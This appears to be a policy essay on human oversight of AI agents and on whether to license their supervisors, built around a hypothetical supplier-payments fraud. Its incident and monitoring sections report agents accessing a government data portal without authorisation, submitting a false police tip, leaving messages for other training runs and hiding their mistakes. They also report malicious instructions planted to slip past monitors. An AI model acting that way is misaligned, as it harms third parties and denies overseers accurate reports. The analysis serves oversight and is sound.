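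Green would keep people involved but reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. Public review of every invoice agent in a private company would be impractical, but requiring evidence that oversight works would still be feasible. The logistics company could test its recruiter by planting wrongly rejected applications in the queue, much as airport security services test their screeners. Article 26 does not expressly require such a test, but the Commission could recommend one in its coming guidelines.

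## How supervising an AI agent differs from supervising a vehicle

The logistics company's accounts clerk and a robotaxi company's remote assistant both oversee software that mostly runs by itself. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped across a junction and is waiting for the assistant's answer, while the clerk's agent has accepted a forged list of new bank details for 400 suppliers and begun paying their invoices into accounts that thieves control.

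| | Stalled robotaxi | Supplier-payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Approved streets, speeds and weather | Approved tools and accounts, but almost any text can arrive |
| Safe stopped state | Usually, though it may block an ambulance | Before a payment run, but not halfway through one |
| Build-up of actions | One car at one junction | 400 payments in under seven minutes, at one a second |
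| Judging the work | A camera picture is often enough | Takes contracts, delivery records or a phone call |
| Visibility of harm | Bystanders see it immediately | Suppliers may notice weeks later |

### Limits and stopping points

Engineers can test a robotaxi on the streets in its operational design domain, and a regulator can write those streets into a permit. The logistics company could also limit what its agent does, for example by capping each payment at €5,000 and letting only a person change a supplier's bank details, which would have prevented this fraud. But such rules don't limit what the agent will encounter. Outsiders send it invoices and emails, some written to mislead it, and nobody can survey every possible email the way engineers survey a city.

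The clerk has one advantage over the remote assistant, because a payment run can usually wait a few hours without harm. The clerk can therefore insist on approving the payments first, whereas a remote driver can't approve each steering movement in advance.

Stopping the agent halfway through a payment run is messier. It has paid some suppliers but not others, and the company's books may not match the bank's. If somebody restarts the agent without checking which payments went through, it may pay the same suppliers again.

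### How people approve and interrupt agents

Programmers were among the first to use AI agents heavily, so the best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude models and found that experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often. The data included sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time required approval for each action unless the user changed the settings.

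Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

This way of working suits programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit. It suits payments less well because the money may have left by the time the clerk interrupts. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its agents' actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, but a payments agent's main job is to take actions that are hard to reverse.

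Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a robotaxi's request for help, this safeguard works only if the software detects a problem, and it may not detect a convincing forgery.

Among Anthropic's business customers and other developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of AI agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, according to classifications made by Claude.

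### A controlled test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people fail to catch a dangerous action. A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers to work on code in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

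Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, which fits the research on vigilance. An AI classifier that reviewed each action before it ran blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

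Anthropic cites these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, and a clerk guarding an employer's money might be more careful. But people approve 97% of requests in real use, which suggests the same habit, although a high approval rate is not wrong in itself because most requests are harmless.

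Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some may simply want something different, but they seem to be reading the plans. For the clerk, this suggests replacing hundreds of separate approvals with one careful review of the day's payment list. Any new bank details would appear at the top, where an overnight change to the details of 400 suppliers would be hard to miss.

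### Checking several days' work

Reviewing whole jobs instead of single steps gets harder as the jobs get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

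METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the 27-hour figure does not transfer directly to accounting, but it gives a sense of scale. It is more than three working days, about as long as an accountant might need to reconcile a year of payments to several hundred suppliers.

An agent can do such a job much faster than a person, but checking the work does not speed up to match. If the agent takes one hour and a proper check takes two, the fan-out formula gives 1.5 agents per person, so one clerk could not keep up with two agents. The check is necessary because a model fails about half the time on jobs at the limit of its time horizon.

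The clerk could instead check a sample, preferably of large payments and recently changed accounts, because a small random sample can easily miss rare errors, as with Utah's prescribing pilots. Choosing what to check requires knowledge of accounting and fraud more than knowledge of AI.

### Incidents that took months to surface

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The government learned of the breach in September. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose it.

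Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that he also said the government did not believe, at that stage, that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI caused only part of the delay. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays within the government.

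In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody detected and reported this for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers similar actions on other real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

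The direct harm seems to have been small in both cases, which probably made them harder to notice. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their system among other spam, and presumably could not tell that an AI had sent it. When a robotaxi blocks a road, the people stuck behind it alert the company. With an agent, the best evidence is often in the operator's logs, so somebody there has to look for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff who check, but the logistics company may not have any. These are also only the cases that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay could be longer.

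OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for publishing such incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer.

A case like the Medicare breach would probably fall into that slow group, even though the third party most needs an early warning. A better rule would have the affected organisation notified within days and the details published later. The deadlines are also voluntary, and Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared disclosure standard. By contrast, robotaxi companies in California must pass a police notice of noncompliance to the state within 72 hours.

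### What a halt does

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system for stopping agents in the company's research systems. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

An agent needs a stream of new output from its model to keep working, and Control Room cuts off that stream. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the process:

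1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software refuses the request, and the model generates nothing more for that job.

The delay comes from a cache in the permission system, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is working again.

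Refusing by default makes sense for research, where interrupting an experiment mostly wastes time and money. It would be riskier for a company whose agents pay suppliers or manage deliveries, because one fault could stop them all halfway through their work. Control Room covers research jobs, and OpenAI has separate ways to shut down the models it offers to customers. The clerk would have to use a stop button in the agent's own software or ask the bank to freeze the account.

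At one payment a second and €2,000 per invoice, a 35-second halt would let another €70,000 leave the account. But if the clerk is on a ten-minute break when the run starts, all €800,000 will have gone before anyone gives the order to stop. Faster detection would therefore save more than a faster halt. But detection helps only if someone acts on it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) notes that an earlier alert at OpenAI had failed to trigger the expected stop.

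Stopping the model also leaves everything it has already done in place:

- Completed payments stay in the thieves' accounts unless a bank can recover them.
- Payments that the agent scheduled for Friday will still go out on Friday, because the bank already has the instructions.
- The forged bank details remain in the supplier list, where another agent or the clerk may use them.
- Emails and files that the agent sent outside the company stay with whoever received them.

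OpenAI's disclosures in September included similar lasting effects. Fried and Sabin describe models that uploaded files to public websites and others that left messages for separate training runs. Stopping the jobs would not have removed the files or messages. Some models had also tried to hide their mistakes, so after a halt the clerk should reconstruct events from the bank's records, not from the agent's summary.

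### AI monitors and what remains for people

Nobody can read thousands of actions an hour, so developers increasingly use AI to monitor agents. At OpenAI, classifiers check a model's internal state for suspicious signs and pass what they find to an automated investigator, which can page human staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

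Anthropic had outside firms test its automated check for Claude Code. One of them, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, much like the forged list of bank details. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. The check at first missed 12% of a different set of attacks, from the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

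A second monitor may help less if it has the same blind spots as the first, which is likely when both are built on similar models. Two monitors that each missed 7% of attacks would both miss only about 0.5% if their errors were independent, but more if their errors overlapped. In Anthropic's experiment, even people's errors overlapped with the software's. The people caught 14% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 5% of those that the automated check missed.

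Automated monitoring also changes which decisions reach a person. When an automated check blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Like a robotaxi's remote assistant, the user may then face an unusual problem without having followed what led to it.

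Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. This advice is compatible with its experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has enough time and information. It would be poor advice for someone who has already handled hundreds of requests that day.

The clerk's most useful work therefore comes before and after the payment run. Beforehand, somebody has to decide which accounts the agent can use, how much it can spend and which changes need a person. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts say basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. OpenAI's Chen blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

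During the run, the clerk has to recognise the few cases that need a closer look and check them without relying on the agent's report, for example by phoning a supplier on a number the company already had. If something has gone wrong, the clerk has to stop the agent, ask the bank to block scheduled payments, correct the supplier list and tell the people affected. This takes some understanding of how agents fail, but it is mostly ordinary accounting and fraud prevention under time pressure.

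## Whether to license the people who supervise AI agents

An accounts clerk needs no licence to supervise the agent that pays a company's suppliers. Lawyers, doctors and legislators have proposed several kinds of AI licence, but nearly all would go to the engineers who build the software, the software itself, or the company that develops or runs it, rather than to a supervisor like the clerk.

### Whom the proposals would license

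Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. An earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), describes how this would work. Congress or the states would require the licence by law, and a body of AI engineers would decide which degrees, exams and experience applicants need. The same body would write binding codes of practice and define what counts as building AI. A professional board could fine or suspend an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for harmful bias. If a victim sued, the court would judge the engineer against the profession's guidelines.

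Sharma expects the licence to protect engineers from pressure by their employers. An engineer pressed to release a product early could reply that this would breach professional standards and expose the company to lawsuits. That is plausible for AI engineers, who are hard to replace, but less so for a clerk who objects to approving 600 payments a day, since the company could probably replace the clerk within a week.

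The barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman made a similar case in the Law Gazette soon after the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023. They give examples of sensitive uses, such as diagnosing cancer, deciding benefit claims and identifying criminals, but they define an AI professional much more broadly, as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business". This definition covers anyone paid to develop AI, including at a charity, but not a clerk who only supervises a finished agent.

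Four health policy researchers would license the software instead. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, written with Ateev Mehrotra, propose treating clinical AI much like a new doctor. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the steps:

1. The AI passes tests of specific skills, such as interpreting images.
2. It works under supervision in an accredited health system, as a trainee doctor would.
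3. It gets a licence for particular functions and patients, which also states how much autonomy it has.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow, and can switch the AI off.
5. The AI repeats updated tests every year, and a public database lists any model that a licensing board has disciplined.

CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working* proposes that the developer hold the licence for the underlying model. Liability would depend on the AI's autonomy, with the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for high-risk functions and the developer liable for lower-risk ones that the AI performs more independently. Clinicians would get guidance on supervising each function, but the plan relies on their existing medical licences and adds no test of whether they can catch the AI's mistakes.

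Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related plan in April 2026 to license AI that treats patients with little or no supervision. Bergman said in an interview with Penn LDI that the AI would have to match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the American medical licensing exam. Its licence would last one or two years and cover a defined range of work in a particular setting. The clinic would have to test the AI on its own patients and report any harm, because much of the risk comes from how a clinic uses a model. The same is true of office agents, since a model that is harmless when it drafts emails becomes dangerous once a company connects it to a bank account.

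Two American policy groups have drafted bills for states to copy. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* covers any system, however autonomous, that does patient-specific work that a human would need a licence to do. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a state board of technologists and clinicians, which would need a two-thirds majority to restrict what AI may do or who can enter the market. This is a questionable rule for a safety regulator, because a minority of the board could block a restriction even after patients had been hurt.

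In *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises an opinion piece that would place duties on the organisations that develop and deploy such AI, without licensing the software. These organisations would have to test the AI's accuracy, provide human oversight, keep records and accept liability for foreseeable harm.

### No licence for agent supervisors yet

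No bill, official standard or statutory scheme appears to license people specifically for supervising AI agents. The closest are state bills on mental health care. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of legislation in all 50 states, reports that four states (Massachusetts, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Texas) have considered requiring professionals to supervise AI services while the services run, or to monitor them continuously. Bills in Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada would have clinicians verify what the AI produces. All of these rely on a licence that the supervisor already holds for other work.

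The main bills in Congress are about companies and their software. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the federal standards agency NIST write guidance for organisations on listing their agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. The sponsors' summary lists no qualifications for the people who would do the monitoring.

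The Office of Sen. Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026) would create a federal registry of trusted consumer agents. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC-vetted registry for AI agent providers* reports that providers would also have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. Any future licence for supervisors would need a similar link, since a regulator must know who supervised an agent before it can discipline them.

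Other bills have less to do with the clerk's job. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* describes a bill that would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. A House discussion draft would license the independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026).

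Britain is building a profession for people who check AI systems on behalf of clients, a job closer to auditing than to daily supervision. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared certifying individuals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. The government chose to start with individuals, partly because certifying a method could imply a consensus that does not exist. In June 2026 a consortium began work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS, the British computing institute that chairs the consortium, goes further and recommends compulsory professional registration for AI practitioners. In a survey reported by the Engineering Council, 82% of British adults supported registration for IT professionals in high-impact AI roles. This is weak evidence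 that registration is worthwhile, because people tend to favour registering professionals when the cost isn't mentioned.

Private companies already sell certificates to agent supervisors. Certiprof's *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)* costs $200 and requires a one-hour exam of 40 multiple-choice questions. Candidates need no course or experience, and the certificate lasts a year. The seller advertises a pass mark of 80% but says this means 28 correct answers out of 40, which is 70%. Tonex's *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)* course appears in an American government training catalogue. NVIDIA certifies people who build agents, and human oversight counts for 5% of its exam. Passing a multiple-choice test of this kind is weak evidence that a clerk could spot a forged invoice.

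### What the supervisor is there to do

Lawmakers need to know what they want the supervisor to achieve before they choose a test. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles a person can play in an automated decision. The table applies these roles to the clerk.

| Role | What the clerk would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong amounts and forged accounts | Knowledge of accounting and fraud |
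| Resilience | Keep suppliers paid when the agent fails | Practice at making payments by hand |
| Justificatory | Explain why the company refused an invoice | Access to the reasons |
| Dignitary | Give an aggrieved supplier a person to talk to | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for mistakes | Real power over the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show auditors that a person took part | Being present |
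| Friction | Slow payments so that errors can surface | Permission to cause delays |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A policy of keeping staff |
| Interface | Help colleagues use the agent | Knowledge of the software |

An exam can test the knowledge a supervisor needs to correct errors, cope with a failure or help colleagues. Most of a supervisor's other roles depend on what the employer allows. For example, a certified clerk cannot slow payments down if the company measures staff by how many they approve per hour.

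Crootof and colleagues also warn of what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the software and add a human supervisor, assuming that person will make up for it. But combining the two creates new problems. For example, supervisors may approve requests out of habit, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done.

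Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole system of people, machines and organisation, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. A personal licence can be part of such a system. The United States licenses nuclear reactor operators individually, but each licence is for a particular plant, and candidates must show that they can run it. US railway companies certify their own train drivers under programmes that a federal agency oversees. Both arrangements tie the credential to real equipment, unlike a general certificate in managing AI agents.

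### An illustration for the supplier-payments agent

The following scheme is an illustration. No country has adopted it, but every part of it already exists somewhere. Suppose it applies to any company whose agents can pay out more than €100,000 a day without a person approving each payment.

| Part | In the accounts department | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Company permit | A regulator approves the spending limits, staffing and alarms, and can suspend the agents | California's permits for driverless-car companies |
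| Certification by task | Separate practical tests for approving a payment run, changing bank details and restarting after a halt | California's certification of remote assistants for each type of request |
| Personal permit | Only for people who can raise the limits, override a block or send money themselves | California's permits for remote drivers |
| Power to stop | The clerk can halt the agent and cancel scheduled payments without asking a manager | The EU's kill-switch rule for trading algorithms |
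| Staged review | A person checks every payment before it leaves, then every payment afterwards, then a sample | Utah's acne-prescribing pilot |
| Incident log | The company records every intervention and gives the regulator the data on request | Germany's rules for driverless vehicles |
| Removal | The company immediately takes a failing supervisor off the task, and tells the next employer | California's rules for remote staff, and British financial references |

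When the forged list of bank details for 400 suppliers arrives overnight, the agent cannot act on it, so the changes go to the clerk who has passed the test on bank details. That clerk phones a few suppliers on numbers the company already had, finds that the changes are forged, and rejects them. If some payments had already gone out, the clerk could have stopped the rest, including any scheduled for Friday.

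Most of the protection in this example comes from limiting what the agent can do, which requires no licence. Banks can help too. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check whether a payee's name matches the account number, although business customers can opt out for bulk payment files. A permit could forbid that opt-out. The clerk's certificate matters more for harder cases, such as a single plausible email from a real supplier's hacked account. The practical test should therefore mix genuine and forged requests, and the company should plant a few more forgeries during the year.

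The staged review would also have to be longer than Utah's. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one payment out of 1,000, a company needs to check about 3,000 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. With 400 suppliers and one payment each a month, that takes seven and a half months. This calculation covers only random mistakes. A thief could wait until the company checks only a sample of payments, so a person should continue to check every change of bank details.

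### Objections to licensing supervisors

Critics can reasonably ask who would count as a supervisor when millions of people use agents at work. A definition like Turner and Goodman's, if extended from developing AI to using it in business, would cover much of the office workforce. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) raises a related doubt about Sharma's plan in *Licensing AI Engineers*. He sees the appeal of licensing engineers but has never thought it feasible, and one reader pointed out that anyone can download a model and run it.

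Licensing rules should define the job by what the agent can do. FINRA's exam requirement does this by covering people responsible for algorithms that generate orders, whatever their job titles. Someone whose agent only drafts emails would not need a license. A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing payments among five agents, so the threshold should apply to the bank accounts they share. Downloaded models are less of a problem for payments, because an agent still needs a bank to move the money, and the bank could ask for the company's permit number.

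Exams could also go out of date within months. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows about tenfold in a year. A syllabus about the quirks of current models would be nearly useless a year later. Another of Schneier's readers noted that licensing suits fields that change slowly and agree on good practice.

Much of what the clerk needs to know changes more slowly, though. Forged invoices existed before computers, and clerks can still catch them by phoning the supplier. Knowledge of the agent itself belongs in the employer's practical test, which staff could repeat whenever the company changes the underlying model. Sharma adds that professional standards normally start out crude and improve. The history of American medicine only partly supports that claim. States began licensing doctors in the late nineteenth century, but Penn LDI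 notes that the Flexner Report still found wide variation in the quality of medical schools in 1910, so an early licence can certify poor training for decades.

The danger of scapegoating individuals is more serious. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis by generative AI, argues that American law concentrates liability on clinicians for failures they have little chance of detecting. It proposes that developers bear more of the liability as their systems act more independently of meaningful human review. *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly proposes shifting liability away from the people who use AI. Licensing could make scapegoating worse, because it gives the public a named person to blame and the regulator an easy way to punish them.

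Bressman and colleagues' plan would reduce the problem by moving liability to developers when the AI acts more freely, though only for lower-risk work. The illustration reduces it by requiring personal permits only for people with direct control and making the company responsible for limits, staffing and alarms. The regulator should also have to examine the supervisor's workload before it withdraws a permit, because otherwise the objection is strong enough to rule out personal permits. An investigation that covers workload could help the clerk by putting the 600 approvals a day on record.

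Supervisors may also work in a different country from the people they affect. A clerk in Manila could oversee an agent that pays Dutch suppliers from a German account. American states license doctors where the patient is, and an equivalent rule would license supervisors in the country where the company holds its permit. That country's regulator could register foreign supervisors, as Florida registers doctors from other states, and suspend the company's permit if it used a barred supervisor. It would still struggle to question or fine the clerk. A firm that does accounts for clients in ten countries might also need ten registrations for each supervisor, a problem like the one the American states' medical licensing compact is meant to ease.

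### Does licensing improve the work?

The last major objection is cost, which economists have studied in many other occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) draws on differences in which jobs each state licenses. Opticians, for example, need a licence in Texas but not in Louisiana. The paper uses national survey data to compare wages, hours and employment in the same occupation across states, after adjusting for general differences between states and between occupations.

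Kleiner and Soltas estimate that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduced employment by 29%. Customers valued the work more, which offset about 80% of the rise in prices. Higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training. They estimate that licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12%, and that workers bore roughly 70% of the loss.

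These figures apply to jobs that some states license and others do not. In occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. In occupations that no state licenses, they estimate no effect. They extrapolated both estimates from the jobs they could compare directly. No state currently licenses agent supervision, which is a reason for caution, but states may not have had time to consider it.

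Willingness to pay is also an indirect measure of quality. Studies that look at quality more directly disagree:

- D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced the number of mothers who died by roughly 7%.
- Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan found that compulsory tests for American teachers raised their pay but did not attract teachers with better academic backgrounds.
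- Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied jobs booked through an online platform for home improvements. Stricter licensing went with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

The result for midwives is the most relevant to high-risk agents, because midwives' training varied enormously and their mistakes killed people. Customer ratings of home improvements are a poor guide to rare disasters, since a customer may be happy with wiring that causes a fire years later. Licensing probably improves work when untrained people cause serious harm that customers cannot detect, and mostly raises prices elsewhere.

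If a licence raised a clerk's €40,000 salary by 15%, it would cost the company €6,000 a year. Preventing one €800,000 fraud in every 133 years of clerks' work would cover that cost. But a shortage of supervisors could do more damage than the higher wages. If 29% fewer people did the job, companies might give each of them more agents to watch, which would weaken the supervision the licence was meant to improve.

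Kleiner and Soltas also assume that nobody outside the transaction gets hurt, and they acknowledge that such harm could justify licensing. The logistics company is therefore a fairly weak case for compulsory licensing. If it pays a thief, it usually still owes the supplier, so it bears most of the loss and already has a good reason to hire careful people. A clinic, or a payroll firm whose agents pay the staff of 200 other companies, is a better candidate. Lawmakers should therefore base the threshold on how much damage an agent can do to outsiders. The €100,000 in the illustration is only a rough substitute for that.

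### Personal licences and their alternatives

Only a personal licence can follow a careless supervisor to every future employer. It also lets an independent board investigate a bad decision before anyone gets hurt, and it may help an employee refuse an unsafe order. These advantages are greatest for the few people who can raise an agent's limits or override its safeguards. For the many more who approve routine requests, a licence would restrict entry to the job without changing their workload or software.

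Company permits let the regulator address those causes. With one decision, it can lower a spending limit or require more staff for every agent the company runs, and suspending the permit stops them all. The proposed Part 108 rules for drones rely on the same reasoning. Sharma objects that licensing companies protects the largest ones, whereas licensed engineers could leave and start competitors. This objection is fair for permits to develop AI, which could require expensive testing, but weaker for permits to use high-risk agents, provided that small users fall below the threshold for needing one.

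Insurance pays victims, which neither a permit nor a licence does. An insurer can also change its conditions at every renewal without waiting for a legislature, and could charge less to a company whose supervisors catch most planted forgeries. Clear liability rules would help such a market develop, a point Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* makes about Bressman and colleagues' plan. However, insurers have few years of loss data to use in setting prices. One faulty model could also cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers may respond to that risk by excluding agents from their policies.

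Voluntary certification is the cheapest option and the easiest to correct. A poor syllabus does little harm if nobody has to follow it, and a good one could later form the basis of a compulsory test. Certificates would also give employers some way to compare applicants, though at present employers would struggle to tell a good certificate from a bad one. The UK government found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation body, and that their quality was hard to judge.

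Company permits are the best choice where agents can seriously harm outsiders, with compulsory insurance so that victims are compensated. Personal permits should cover only the people with direct control, at least until someone shows that licensed supervisors catch more mistakes than unlicensed ones. A regulator could test this fairly cheaply by having companies plant the same errors for both groups to catch. For the logistics company, a cap on payments, a second person to check changes of bank details and a voluntary certificate would probably be enough.
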